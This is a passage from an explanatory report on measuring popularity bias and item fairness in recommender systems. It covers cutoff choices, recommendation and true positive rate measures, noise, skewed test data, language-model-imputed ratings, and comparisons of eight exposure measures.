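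### Does the cutoff change which system looks better?

The choice of cutoff can change which of two systems has the higher APLT, as the toy example shows. If the head is A and B, a system that recommends C and D to everyone has an APLT of 1.0, against 0.3 for the original lists. If the head is A to E, the same system has an APLT of 0, against 0.1 for the original lists.

There is little direct evidence from real data on how the cutoff affects results. In their survey, Klimashevskaia and colleagues write that the threshold "can substantially impact the outcome of the experiments", and they cite studies that put the top 20, 10 or 1 per cent of items in the head and reached different results. Those studies were not designed to test the cutoff, and Klimashevskaia and colleagues warn that differences in datasets, algorithms and settings also make results diverge. Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2019)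 left other ways of dividing the items to future work.

Accuracy comparisons offer indirect evidence that the cutoff can affect results. *Not All Branches Are Equal* ranks recommenders separately by how well they predict head items and tail items. SEATER ranked much higher on tail items, and RRS ranked higher on head items. The paper's own method had the best average recall on both groups, so its lead does not depend on one group alone. Moving a large block of items from one group to the other could change the order of methods like SEATER and RRS.

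Researchers could easily check this for APLT, because they can score finished lists under several cutoffs without retraining any models. The check is harder for methods like the 2019 re-ranking, which use the cutoff to build the lists, because a new cutoff would change the recommendations as well as the score. Using the same cutoff to build and score the lists also gives such methods an advantage over competitors that were not built around it.

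### Measures without a cutoff

ARP, catalogue coverage and the Gini index don't require a cutoff, but each misses something that dividing items into groups can show. Recommenders with similar ARP can differ widely in coverage, as the 2019 experiments showed. The Gini index ignores how popular the recommended items were beforehand. In the toy example, it would still be 0.66 if none of the hits appeared and J was on four lists, I on three, and H, G and E on one each.

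On MovieLens, Discrepancy Minimization raised catalogue coverage from 19 to 52 per cent and lowered the Gini index from 0.885 to 0.623, by far the best results of the five remedies in the 2021 study. Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2021) consider these values misleading because the method recommended many films only a few times each. That criticism is partly unfair, since with ten slots for each of 6,040 users, perfectly equal exposure would give each film only about 16 recommendations. The more serious limitation is that neither measure shows which films lost slots. The three-group comparison showed that many of the slots came from middle films.

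A curve can keep this information without fixing a cutoff. Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2021) sorted the films from most to least popular and plotted the cumulative share of ratings, and of recommendation slots, at each rank. The 111 most popular films hold 20 per cent of the ratings. They fill more than 64 per cent of the slots under RankALS, more than 74 per cent under another form of matrix factorisation, and every slot under a method that recommends films similar to those a user has rated. However, two curves can cross, and then the choice of rank again decides which system looks less biased.

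## Recommendation rates item by item: films and online courses

Boratto and colleagues considered any division of items into head and long tail arbitrary, and in 2020 they proposed two measures that need no cutoff. Each measure is based on a recommendation rate for every item and shows how equal those rates are across the catalogue. Only one of the rates depends on what users want, and researchers disagree about which of the two a system should equalise.

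Boratto and colleagues tested their measures on MovieLens 1M and on COCO, which contains 617,588 ratings of 30,399 online courses by 37,704 learners. Ratings are more concentrated in COCO, where half belong to 1,401 courses, under 5 per cent of the total. In MovieLens, half belong to 452 films, or 12 per cent. The average film has 269 ratings and the average course only 20, so the results for courses are less reliable.

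### Two rates for each item

An item's recommendation rate is the fraction of the users who could receive it that do receive it:

Recommendation rate = users with the item in their top-k list ÷ users who have never interacted with it

The denominator excludes people who have already used the item, which matters for popular items. A film that 3,040 of the 6,040 MovieLens users have rated can be recommended only to the other 3,000, so appearing on 300 lists gives it a rate of 10 per cent. A film with 40 ratings must appear on 600 lists for the same rate. Equal recommendation rates therefore require more exposure for less popular films.

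The true positive rate uses the held-back part of the data, called the test set, as evidence of what users want:

True positive rate = test users who want the item and have it in their top-k list ÷ test users who want the item

A user "wants" an item if the test set contains an interaction between the two, even a low rating.

In the toy example, the five new users receive the lists AB, AB, AC, AF and BD. Suppose that the first user later chooses A and B, the second and third each choose A and E, the fourth chooses A, B and F, and the fifth chooses H. The rates are then:

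| Item | Past interactions | Recommendation rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 4/4 = 1 |
| B | 20 | 3/5 = 0.6 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| C | 10 | 1/5 = 0.2 | none |
| D | 8 | 1/5 = 0.2 | none |
| E | 6 | 0/5 = 0 | 0/2 = 0 |
| F | 5 | 1/5 = 0.2 | 1/1 = 1 |
| G | 4 | 0/5 = 0 | none |
| H | 3 | 0/5 = 0 | 0/1 = 0 |
| I | 2 | 0/5 = 0 | none |
| J | 2 | 0/5 = 0 | none |

F has a quarter of A's recommendation rate but the same true positive rate, because the system found the only person who wanted it.

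### Item Statistical Parity and Item Equal Opportunity

Boratto and colleagues summarise each set of rates with the Gini index, subtracted from 1 so that a higher score means more equality:

Item Statistical Parity (ISP) = 1 − Gini index of the recommendation rates

Item Equal Opportunity (IEO) = 1 − Gini index of the true positive rates

The toy lists have an ISP of 0.34. Five items have no true positive rate because nobody in the test data wants them, which makes the rate zero divided by zero. The published formula doesn't cover this case. Leaving these items out gives an IEO of 0.52, and counting them as zeros gives 0.26.

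The Gini index ignores how popular the items are, so a low score shows only that a system treats items unequally. Showing that popular items benefit requires a separate check.

### How four recommenders scored

Boratto and colleagues compared four recommenders. Random picks items by chance, and MostPop recommends the same few popular items to everyone. The other two learn from the data. NeuMF, a neural network, predicts whether a user chose an item, and BPR (Bayesian Personalized Ranking) learns which of two items a user prefers.

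The paper plots the four sets of scores as curves and gives no table of values. Random has the highest ISP by design, though even it would not reach 1. With ten recommendations per user, each film would appear on about 16 lists on average, and chance variation would lower ISP to roughly 0.86. If MostPop gave everyone the same ten films, its ISP would be about 0.003. NeuMF and BPR both scored far below Random on ISP, and MostPop, NeuMF and BPR all had low IEO. Inequality was greater for BPR than for NeuMF, for courses than for films, and for short lists than for long ones.

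To find out why, the researchers checked how often each model scored items a user had chosen above items the user had not chosen. When the chosen film was a hit and the other was from the middle group, BPR ordered them correctly 98 per cent of the time. When the middle-group film was the chosen one, BPR was correct only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, while NeuMF was correct 71 per cent of the time. For courses, the figures on this harder comparison were 61 per cent for BPR and 89 per cent for NeuMF.

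Later work suggests where BPR stores this preference for popular items. A BPR-based model describes each item with a list of numbers, which can be drawn as an arrow. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition*, found that these arrows line up along one dominant direction, and that the distance an item extends in that direction correlates almost perfectly with its popularity (0.99). Other methods also favour popular items. *Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering-Based Multimedia Recommender Systems* (2022) tested four algorithms on music, films, books and anime. More popular items appeared on more recommendation lists in all 16 combinations, and the relationship was weak in only one.

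Boratto and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias. Their method balances the training examples, so that the item a user did not choose is more popular than the chosen one in half of the cases and less popular in the other half. It also penalises the model if its errors depend on popularity. They compared it with other remedies, including Smooth, the re-ranking method from the 2019 experiment:

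| Recommender and remedy | MovieLens ISP | MovieLens IEO | COCO ISP | COCO IEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR with Smooth | 0.093 | 0.109 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| BPR with the new training method | 0.132 | 0.142 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| NeuMF with Smooth | 0.215 | 0.195 | 0.041 | 0.075 |
| NeuMF with the new training method | 0.347 | 0.241 | 0.256 | 0.005 |

Even the best of these scores is far from 1. Boratto and colleagues write that their method achieved higher IEO than the alternatives, but its IEO was the lowest for NeuMF on COCO. There, the method recommended 96 per cent of the courses to at least one learner, against 40 per cent with Smooth, but it mostly missed the learners who wanted them, and NDCG, the measure of ranking accuracy, fell from 0.036 to 0.007.

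### Rates for groups of items

The same two rates work for groups. Zhu, Wang and Caverlee (2021), in *Fairness-aware Personalized Ranking Recommendation via Adversarial Learning*, define a group's recommendation rate as the number of list places its items take, divided by the number of places they could take if every user received every item in the group that they had not yet used. Ranking-based statistical parity (RSP) measures how much this rate varies between groups:

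RSP = standard deviation of the groups' recommendation rates ÷ mean of the groups' recommendation rates

Ranking-based equal opportunity (REO) applies the same calculation to true positive rates. For both measures, 0 means perfect equality and lower is fairer, unlike ISP and IEO, where higher is fairer.

If A and B are the head in the toy example, they fill 7 of the 10 places they could take, a rate of 0.7. The eight long-tail items fill 3 of 40, a rate of 0.075, so RSP is 0.81. The test users made six choices from the head, and the system recommended five of them (0.83). It recommended one of their four choices from the long tail (0.25), so REO is 0.54. Grouping avoids the problem of items that nobody in the test data chose, as long as somebody chose another item in the group.

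Zhu, Wang and Caverlee grouped items by genre or product category, not by popularity. But some genres are much more popular than others, so the results still bear on popularity. These are the figures for BPR's top ten on MovieLens:

| Genre | Ratings per film | Recommendation rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 580 | 1.31% | 16.8% |
| Adventure | 485 | 1.02% | 15.8% |
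| Crime | 412 | 0.89% | 13.0% |
| Romance | 330 | 0.67% | 12.0% |
| Children's | 291 | 0.49% | 10.5% |
| Horror | 231 | 0.35% | 10.1% |

Science fiction films had 2.5 times as many ratings each as horror films, but BPR recommended them at 3.7 times the rate, so it exaggerated the difference in the data. The gap was smaller among users who wanted the films, to whom BPR recommended science fiction at 1.7 times the rate of horror. RSP was 0.41 and REO was 0.19.

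On Amazon products, the true positive rates did not follow popularity in this way. Pet products had fewer than half as many purchases per item as groceries, yet their true positive rate was slightly higher (7.8 against 7.1 per cent). Office products were more popular than pet products, but their rate was only 2.0 per cent. Zhu, Wang and Caverlee nevertheless describe the rates on all three of their datasets as basically following popularity.

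They then added a second model to BPR's training that predicts an item's group from the score BPR gives it, and trained BPR to make those predictions fail. Using this method to equalise recommendation rates on MovieLens cut RSP for the top 15 from 0.41 to 0.09 and lowered accuracy by 5 per cent. Using it to equalise true positive rates there cut REO from 0.19 to 0.05 without lowering accuracy. On Amazon, equalising true positive rates cut REO by 42 per cent and lowered accuracy by 10 per cent.

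Recommendation rates for whole genres hide inequality within each genre, just as rates for popularity bands do. A system could equalise the rates across genres by recommending one famous horror film to everyone and no other horror films.

### Popularity and position: PRU and PRI

In 2021, Zhu, He and colleagues, including Caverlee, also published measures that refer to popularity directly. *Popularity-Opportunity Bias in Collaborative Filtering* tests whether a system ranks the more popular of two items higher when a user wants both. For one MovieLens user who wanted four films, both models tested placed the more popular films higher. One very popular film reached the top 100 for 94 per cent of the people who wanted it, while a much less popular one did not reach it for anyone who wanted it.

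Their two measures use Spearman's rank correlation, which shows how closely two orderings agree. It runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical).

PRU (popularity-rank correlation for users) = −1 × average over users of [correlation between popularity and list position, across the items the user wants]

PRI (popularity-rank correlation for items) = −1 × [correlation between an item's popularity and its average list position among the users who want it, across all items]

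The minus sign is needed because position 1 is the top of the list. A value near 1 means that popular items rank higher even among items that users want. Positions are ranks in the whole catalogue, not just the top k.

The fourth toy user wants A, B and F, which have 40, 20 and 5 past interactions. Suppose the system ranks A first, F second and B fifth. Ranking by popularity would also put A first, but it would put B ahead of F. The correlation is −0.5, so this user adds 0.5 to the average.

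| Dataset | Interactions per item | PRU, MF | PRU, BPR | PRI, MF | PRI, BPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 214 | 0.835 | 0.779 | 0.980 | 0.969 |
| Amazon apps | 38 | 0.567 | 0.636 | 0.609 | 0.692 |
| Epinions | 22 | 0.684 | 0.708 | 0.535 | 0.573 |
| Ciao | 11 | 0.542 | 0.591 | 0.363 | 0.433 |

MF is matrix factorisation trained to reproduce the recorded interactions. Ciao, like Epinions, is a collection of product reviews. All the values are clearly positive. On MovieLens, popularity almost completely determined the order of the films' average positions.

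Newer models still show the bias. *PBiLoss* (Naeimi and Chehreghani, 2025) tested LightGCN, which treats users and items as a network and describes each one by averaging its neighbours. On a MovieLens dataset, LightGCN had a PRU of 0.57 and a PRI of 0.82. Its NDCG was 0.349 for the most popular fifth of films and 0.045 for the rest. Adding a penalty during training lowered PRU and PRI by up to 10 per cent, with little effect on accuracy. One version of the penalty trains the model to score a less popular item above a more popular one when the user chose both. This ordering lowers PRU even though the user never expressed that preference.

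PRU and PRI also ignore the size of the difference. The first toy user wants A and B, and the system ranks A first and B second. This user contributes 1 to PRU, the worst possible value, although both items are on the list. A low true positive rate shows that people are missing items they want, but a high PRU does not.

### Which rate should be equal?

Zhu, He and colleagues argue against equal recommendation rates. If a user likes a popular film and dislikes an obscure one, ranking the popular one higher is correct. Ranking the two similarly would make the list worse for the user and take deserved attention from the popular film. On this view, unequal rates are evidence of bias only if users want the items equally.

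The NeuMF result on COCO supports this argument. ISP was six times as high as with Smooth, but true positive rates became less equal and the model lost most of its accuracy. This is one result with one model, and the same training method raised both scores on MovieLens, although accuracy on the ordinary test set fell there too. Still, it shows that a system can come closer to equal recommendation rates by recommending courses people do not want.

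Boratto and colleagues use both measures, as do Zhu, Wang and Caverlee, and both groups say that the choice depends on what the system recommends. Equal recommendation rates suit people, such as job candidates of different genders or races, and sensitive items such as loans or political news, because lower demand for a group may result from discrimination. Equal true positive rates suit films, songs and most products, where demand is some evidence of what people enjoy. Boratto and colleagues add that tourists accepted recommendations more readily when these still favoured popular items to some extent.

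The weakness of equal true positive rates is that they take demand as given. If 1,000 people want one film and 10 want another, a rate of 20 per cent for both means 200 correct recommendations for the first and 2 for the second. That is fair if the first film is better or appeals to more people, but less clearly fair if more people want it only because the system showed it to everybody last year.

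*Popularity Bias Is Not Always Evil* found that popular items had higher average ratings on many datasets, which suggests that popularity partly reflects quality. On a considerable number of others, the relationship between popularity and ratings was weak or even negative. The paper proposes a model that splits an item's popularity into a fixed part, which it treats as quality, and a part that depends on recent clicks, which it treats as conformity. The model learns both but leaves out the second when it makes recommendations. However, an item that a platform has promoted steadily for years would also have a stable advantage, and the model would treat that as quality.

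A simulation can separate demand from visibility, because the researcher knows who wants what. *Evolution of Popularity Bias* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used matrix factorisation to fill in the missing preferences of 1,000 users from each of MovieLens and Ciao, and treated the completed data as the users' true preferences. A simulated system first showed everyone random items. It then recommended 20 items at a time over 40,000 visits and retrained every 50 visits. The study measured bias with the Gini index of the items' true positive rates, with items ordered by audience size. The index is positive when items with larger audiences have higher rates and negative when items with smaller audiences do.

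Random recommendations kept the measure near zero. Matrix factorisation quickly raised it to nearly the level of a system that ranked items by clicks alone. So unequal true positive rates developed even though every item started with the same visibility and nobody's tastes changed. Training only on clicks from random recommendations slowed the increase but did not stop it, because items with larger audiences still collected more clicks. Random recommendations eventually collected more clicks than ranking by clicks did. However, the simulated tastes came from matrix factorisation, and real tastes may be less regular.

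For films and courses, the true positive rate is the better test of whether a system treats items with known audiences equally. It cannot be calculated for items whose audience nobody has had a chance to discover. Recommending some of these items at random would slightly reduce accuracy, but it would give the system evidence about them that neither measure can provide.

### One more hit can double the rate

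If ten test users want an item and the system recommends it to one of them, the item's true positive rate is 10 per cent. Recommending it to a second of these users raises the rate to 20 per cent. For an item that 1,000 test users want, recommending it to one more of them raises the rate by 0.1 percentage points.

This noise makes a fair system look unfair. Suppose every item has a 10 per cent chance of reaching each user who wants it, and ten test users want each item. By chance, about 35 per cent of the items would have no hits, 39 per cent would have one and 26 per cent would have two or more. IEO would be about 0.5, although the system treats all items alike. With 100 test users per item, IEO would be about 0.83.

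Courses on COCO have 20 ratings on average, so holding back a fifth of them for testing would leave about four test users per course. The same calculation gives an IEO of about 0.30, or only 0.08 if the chance of reaching each user is 2 per cent instead of 10. Boratto and colleagues found less equal opportunities on the sparser dataset, and noise alone would produce that pattern. It is therefore risky to compare IEO between datasets. Comparing two systems on the same dataset is safer, but a more accurate system will have less noise in its rates and can score higher for that reason alone.

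Noise distorts PRI in the opposite direction, because random variation in average positions weakens any correlation. In the results of Zhu, He and colleagues, PRI rises with the number of interactions per item, from Ciao to Epinions to apps to MovieLens. Either popularity matters more on dense data, or noise lowers PRI on sparse data. PRU has the same problem for individual users, since a user with only two test items can contribute only −1 or 1. Zhu, He and colleagues did not report significance tests for PRU because most users had too few test items.

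Grouping items reduces the noise, since a genre has far more test users than a film, but it again requires choosing group boundaries. Another option is to simulate a perfectly fair system on the same test data, as in the calculation above, and report how far the real system falls short of it.

### Test data record mostly popular items

Even with plenty of test users, the test data share the skew of the training data. Researchers have known since at least 2010 that this affects accuracy scores. *Recommender Systems* (2023), an introduction to the field, credits Cremonesi and colleagues with observing that offline tests reward systems for recommending popular items. It calls the effect a "self-fulfilling prophecy" when researchers split the data at random, because the items with the most training data also have the most test data. Splitting by date does not fix this, since popular items tend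 to stay popular.

In the toy example, the five users make ten choices in the test data, and their personal lists contain six of them. Recommending A and B to everyone also finds six. Four of the ten choices are A, so a system gets much of its score from A alone.

One early method, which Steck proposed in 2011 and Zhu, Zhao and colleagues describe, changes the recommendations by dividing each predicted score by the item's number of clicks raised to a power α. If α is 0, nothing changes. Suppose A has a score of 0.9 and 40 clicks, and J has a score of 0.6 and 2 clicks. With α = 0.1, A still scores higher, at 0.62 against 0.56. With α = 0.2, J scores higher, at 0.52 against 0.43. A small change in α can therefore reorder many lists, which would usually lower accuracy on an ordinary test because the test data contain few choices like J.

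Another response is to change the test so that every item has the same number of test ratings. Boratto and colleagues did this with an approach from Bellogín and colleagues (2017), who studied these biases in accuracy measures. If the toy example keeps only one choice of each item, five choices remain. Recommending A and B to everyone finds two of them, and the personal lists find two or three, depending on which user's choice of B is kept.

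The NDCG of BPR, NeuMF and MostPop fell on the balanced test. Boratto and colleagues conclude that these systems look accurate mostly because they recommend popular items. The balanced test also changed how they judged methods for reducing popularity bias. With BPR on MovieLens, their own training method had an NDCG of 0.073 on the full test, against 0.128 for a method that gives less popular items more weight. Both scored 0.012 on the balanced test. The researchers treat the balanced comparison as the valid one and describe the loss of accuracy as negligible.

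That conclusion is too generous because a balanced test gives every item equal weight, so it measures how well a system serves items rather than users, who mostly choose popular items. It also discards most of the test data, and when all scores are close to 0.012, the differences between them are hard to distinguish from chance. Like the full test, it treats every item without a recorded choice as unwanted.

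### Filling the gaps with a language model

Otero and Parapar tried to add the missing judgements in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026). They ran a range of recommenders, from random choice and plain popularity to matrix factorisation, on 32 million MovieLens ratings and the six million book ratings in Goodbooks-10k. They pooled each system's top 100 items for 500 users per dataset, then asked a language model how each user would have rated the pooled items that the user had not rated in the test data. Meta released the model, Llama 4 Scout, in 2025, and it is well behind today's best models.

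The model first summarised a user's past ratings as a description of their tastes, with instructions for judging new items. It then used the summary to rate each item. The researchers compared this with giving the model only the past ratings, and with giving it both the ratings and the summary.

They first checked the model against real ratings it had not seen. Given only the past ratings, it was off by an average of 0.62 stars on MovieLens. Given only the summary, it was off by 1.11, and given both, by 0.91. In all three cases, the recommenders ranked in almost the same order of accuracy on the model's ratings as on the real ones.

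They mainly tested whether systems with higher accuracy scores also recommended more popular items. They ranked the systems by accuracy and by ARP (the average popularity of recommended items), then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of systems in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. If the added judgements lower τ, accuracy scores are less closely related to popularity. The table shows the change in τ when the model rated only the missing pairs. AP (average precision) is another accuracy score, which is higher when wanted items are placed nearer the top.

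| What the model was given | MovieLens, AP | MovieLens, NDCG | Goodbooks, AP | Goodbooks, NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of tastes | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.01 | +0.18 |
| Past ratings | +0.04 | −0.09 | −0.06 | +0.08 |
| Both | −0.21 | −0.20 | −0.02 | +0.06 |

On MovieLens, the link between accuracy and popularity weakened in five of the six comparisons. A fall of 0.21 means roughly one pair of systems in ten switched from the popularity order to its reverse. On Goodbooks, the link grew stronger for NDCG and hardly changed for AP. Otero and Parapar had predicted that the method would not help there, because Goodbooks contains only the 10,000 most popular books from its source. Any new judgement is about a popular book, so filling the gaps can't reveal demand for obscure ones.

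The paper reports changes in τ but not the starting values, so accuracy scores on MovieLens may still correlate closely with popularity after τ falls by 0.2. Otero and Parapar also conclude that the method weakens this correlation in general, but the results on Goodbooks and with the prompt containing only past ratings do not support that.

A weaker link also does not prove that the model's judgements are better. The prompt with past ratings alone matched real ratings most closely and weakened the link least. Otero and Parapar suggest that a user's list of famous films prompts the model to overrate other famous films, but they did not test this. The results also fit the opposite explanation, that a vague summary of tastes may lead the model to approve of many plausible films, including obscure ones the user would not enjoy. To tell which is right, researchers would have to show users the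 films in the pool that they have not rated and ask for their opinions.

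## Eight exposure measures tested on the same recommendations

True positive rates depend on test data that mostly record popular items. Measures of exposure alone avoid this problem because they use only the finished lists and the size of the catalogue. Rampisela and colleagues, whose 2023 paper supplied the Gini formula for the toy example, collected all eight such measures for individual items published by August 2022. They tested the measures on the same recommendations and showed that each has at least one flaw that can make its scores misleading.

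### What the eight measures compute

The table shows the values of all eight measures for the toy lists AB, AB, AC, AF and BD. Five of the ten items have exposures of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the other five have zero exposure.

| Measure | What it computes | Toy lists | Fairer when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain's index | Number of slots squared ÷ (number of items × sum of squared exposures) | 0.357 | Higher |
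| Qualification Fairness | Share of items on at least one list, the same as catalogue coverage | 0.5 | Higher |
| Entropy | −1 × sum over items of p × log p, where p is the item's share of all slots | 0.616 | Higher |
| Gini index | Inequality of exposure across all pairs of items | 0.66 | Lower |
| Fraction of satisfied items | Share of items that get at least an equal share of the slots, rounded down | 0.5 | Higher |
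| Coverage disparity (VoCD) | Average relative gap in exposure between similar recommended items | 0.45 | Lower |
| II-D | Squared distance from random exposure, averaged over every pair of a user and an item | 0.132 | Lower |
| AI-D | The same distance, after averaging each item's exposure over all users | 0.066 | Lower |

The entropy score uses base-10 logarithms because there are 10 items, so equal exposure would score 1. The coverage disparity score treats all items as similar, as Rampisela and colleagues did in their experiments.

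Jain's index comes from research on computer networks. When every item shown gets the same exposure, the index is easy to interpret because it equals the share of the catalogue shown. If six of ten items appear once each, the index is 6²/(10 × 6) = 0.6. If the six items appear 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times, the index is 9²/(10 × 17) = 0.476, although the system still shows 60 per cent of the catalogue. The lists printed in the 2023 paper for this second example contain only five different items and would give an index of 0.426. Rampisela's thesis, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, prints lists that match the example.

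For the fraction of satisfied items, the number of appearances an item needs depends on the number of slots and items. The toy example has ten slots for ten items, so an item needs only one appearance to count as satisfied. The version of MovieLens 1M that Rampisela and colleagues used has 3,307 films and 6,038 users with ten slots each, so a film must appear on at least 18 lists. A film that appears on 17 lists counts the same as one that never appears.

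II-D and AI-D account for users who stop before the end of a list. First place counts as 1, second as 0.8, third as 0.64 and so on. Random lists would give each item in the toy example an average exposure of (1 + 0.8)/10 = 0.18 per user, and both measures use this as the target.

### Best and worst scores that no system can reach

The Gini index cannot exceed 0.8 in the toy example, as noted earlier, which makes 0.66 worse than it looks. In general the limit is 1 − k/n, where n is the number of items, and a system reaches it by giving every user the same k items. Rampisela and colleagues correct for this by rescaling:

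Rescaled score = (score − lowest possible score) ÷ (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

For the toy lists, the rescaled Gini index is 0.66/0.8 = 0.825. The same correction works for four other measures:

| Measure | Toy lists | Worst possible | Best possible | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain's index | 0.357 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.196 |
| Catalogue coverage | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Entropy | 0.616 | 0.301 | 1 | 0.451 |
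| Fraction of satisfied items | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Gini index (lower is fairer) | 0.66 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.825 |

Rescaling gives all five measures the same endpoints, but the scores in between are still not comparable. The toy lists are 45 per cent of the way from worst to best by entropy, 20 per cent by Jain's index and 17.5 per cent by the Gini index.

When there are fewer slots than items, the fair end of the scale is also out of reach. Suppose each toy user gets only one recommendation. Five slots cannot cover ten items, so the fairest outcome is five different items appearing once each. The Gini index is then 0.5, which is 1 minus the ratio of slots to items. This is the best possible score, even though it is only halfway along the scale from 0 to 1. Recommending A to everyone would score 0.9. Jain's index and catalogue coverage cannot exceed 0.5 in this case.

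A smaller problem is that the Gini index cannot reach zero when the slots do not divide equally among the items. With three recommendations per user, the toy example has 15 slots for ten items. The most even split recommends five items twice and five once, which gives a Gini index of about 0.17.

The effect of rescaling depends on the data. On Last.fm listening records with 1,859 users and 2,823 artists, the lowest possible Gini index is 0.34 with one recommendation per user and 0.04 with ten. The highest possible Jain's index rises from 0.66 with one recommendation to 0.99 with three, then falls to 0.98 with five, so scores for lists of different lengths are not directly comparable. On MovieLens with ten recommendations, rescaling has little effect, changing one recommender's Gini index from 0.889 to 0.891. It matters more for short lists, small catalogues such as insurance products, and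 very large ones such as the music collection LFM-1b, which has more items than recommendation slots.

The rescaled measures can still fall slightly short of their most unfair value, because the correction assumes that a system may recommend any item to any user, while offline tests usually exclude items the user already knows. On MovieLens, a system that gave each user the most popular films they had not yet rated recommended 135 different films in total and had a rescaled Gini index of 0.996.

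Some measures have no simple formula for their limits. One version of the Gini index gives less weight to lower places in the list. If two users each receive all three items in a catalogue, only the order can vary, so this weighted index ranges only from 0.037 to 0.156. Rampisela and colleagues found a general correction for it only when there are at least as many items as slots. They could not derive the exact limits of coverage disparity, II-D or AI-D.

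### Other flaws

Jain's index reflects how often each item is recommended, which catalogue coverage ignores. If three of five items appear twice each, both measures are 0.6. If the three items appear 3, 2 and 1 times, coverage stays at 0.6 but Jain's index falls to 0.514. The paper prints these two Jain scores the wrong way round. In the Last.fm data, ItemKNN (which recommends artists chosen by the same users) and BPR each recommended 43 per cent of the artists, but their Jain's indices were 0.051 and 0.081 respectively.

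The entropy formula is undefined if any item has no exposure, because it takes the logarithm of zero. In the experiments, every recommender left some items with no exposure on every dataset. Omitting these items from the calculation avoids this and gives the same result as the usual convention in information theory of counting 0 × log 0 as 0.

The fraction of satisfied items fails when there are fewer slots than items. An equal share of the slots is then less than one appearance and rounds down to zero, so every item counts as satisfied. If every toy user gets only item A, the score is still 1, the best possible. Rampisela and colleagues leave this flaw uncorrected because the rounded share is central to the measure.

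Coverage disparity depends on which items researchers treat as similar. The toy lists score (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75 if only A and C count as similar, but 0, the score for perfect fairness, if only C and D do. The measure also leaves out items that the system never recommends. On Last.fm, a system that showed 27 artists scored as fairer than one that showed 411.

The experiments also showed that II-D can't distinguish between recommenders when each user gets one list. Every list has one item in first place, one in second and so on, and II-D is the same whichever items they are. All seven recommenders scored 0.00097 on Last.fm.

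### Seven recommenders on the same data

Rampisela and colleagues trained seven recommenders on six datasets of music, films, books and Amazon products. The newest recommender dates from 2019, but much of what the experiments showed about the measures is arithmetic and would hold for newer systems. These are five of the recommenders on MovieLens, with ten recommendations per user:

| Recommender | NDCG (accuracy) | Jain's index | Catalogue coverage | Entropy, rescaled | Satisfied items | Gini index |
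|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop (most popular films) | 0.056 | 0.007 | 0.041 | 0.187 | 0.021 | 0.993 |
| ItemKNN | 0.074 | 0.023 | 0.188 | 0.436 | 0.070 | 0.971 |
| SLIM (learns which films predict others) | 0.076 | 0.045 | 0.236 | 0.553 | 0.115 | 0.943 |
| BPR | 0.078 | 0.068 | 0.444 | 0.651 | 0.165 | 0.893 |
| MultiVAE (neural network that reconstructs a user's history) | 0.072 | 0.065 | 0.486 | 0.653 | 0.168 | 0.889 |

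Scores from Jain's index, entropy and AI-D don't mean much on their own. MultiVAE's lists look very unfair by Jain's index (0.065) but fairly even by entropy (0.653). Every system would look nearly perfect by AI-D, because its scores were so close to zero that they differed only from the fourth decimal place.

The measures agreed much more on which systems were fairer. Rampisela and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. Without II-D, τ between the exposure measures was at least 0.81 on MovieLens. With seven systems, a τ of 0.81 means that two measures ordered two of the 21 pairs of systems differently. On Last.fm, τ was at least 0.71, except between coverage disparity and the other measures, where it ranged from 0.43 to 0.71.

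This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Six of the 21 pairs include Pop, which almost every measure ranked last, so agreement on those pairs is easy. The correlations were also not statistically significant on any dataset under the stricter of Rampisela and colleagues' tests. The measures can disagree where the choice is close. On MovieLens, Jain's index ranked BPR above MultiVAE, while coverage, entropy, the fraction of satisfied items and the Gini index ranked MultiVAE higher.

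Systems that spread exposure more evenly were not always much less accurate. On Last.fm, BPR had an NDCG of 0.223 and showed 43 per cent of the artists, while MultiVAE had an NDCG of 0.219 and showed 68 per cent. The trade-off was clearer within a single system's lists. When the researchers replaced the artists in places 1 to 5 of BPR's Last.fm lists with those in places 5 to 9, accuracy fell by about half or more, depending on the measure, and the Gini index improved only from about 0.91 to 0.87.

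### One hit on every list

A synthetic test showed how differently the measures respond to the same improvement. It had 1,000 users, 10,000 items and ten slots per user. At first, all users received the same ten items. The researchers then replaced these step by step with items that the user wanted and nobody else had received, until every item appeared exactly once.

One step before the end, a single item was still on everyone's list and filled a tenth of all slots. The other slots held 9,000 different items. Coverage, rescaled entropy and the fraction of satisfied items had all reached 0.9. By the formulas, the Gini index would be 0.19, which also indicates fairly even exposure. But Jain's index was only 0.01, because it squares each item's exposure, and the 1,000 recommendations of that single item added a million to the sum of squares.

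The measures can therefore rank two systems in opposite orders. Suppose one system gives every toy user A plus a different second item, and another shows A to E twice each. The first has higher coverage (0.6 against 0.5), but the second does better on Jain's index (0.33 against 0.5), entropy (0.65 against 0.70) and the Gini index (0.6 against 0.5). Coverage or the fraction of satisfied items is the better choice for detecting that many items never appear, while Jain's index is more sensitive to one popular item appearing in every list.

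### Which measure to use

Rampisela and colleagues base their advice on whether the aim is to compare systems or to judge one system alone.

| Purpose | Recommended measure |
|---|---|
| Compare systems on the same data with lists of the same length | Original versions of Jain's index, coverage, the Gini index or satisfied items, or corrected entropy |
| Judge how close one system is to the fairest or unfairest possible outcome | Rescaled versions of the same five measures |
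| Report what share of the catalogue users see | Original coverage, together with the highest share that the slots allow |
| Give less weight to lower places in the list | Rescaled weighted Gini index, preferably when slots do not outnumber items |

Rescaling never changed the ranking of the systems in their tests, so it doesn't help compare systems on one dataset. They warn against using the fraction of satisfied items when there are fewer slots than items, and they discourage using coverage disparity, II-D and AI-D at all. They advise against calling a system fair or unfair based on a single score, even a rescaled one, because the measures have different scales.

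### Measures that combine fairness with relevance

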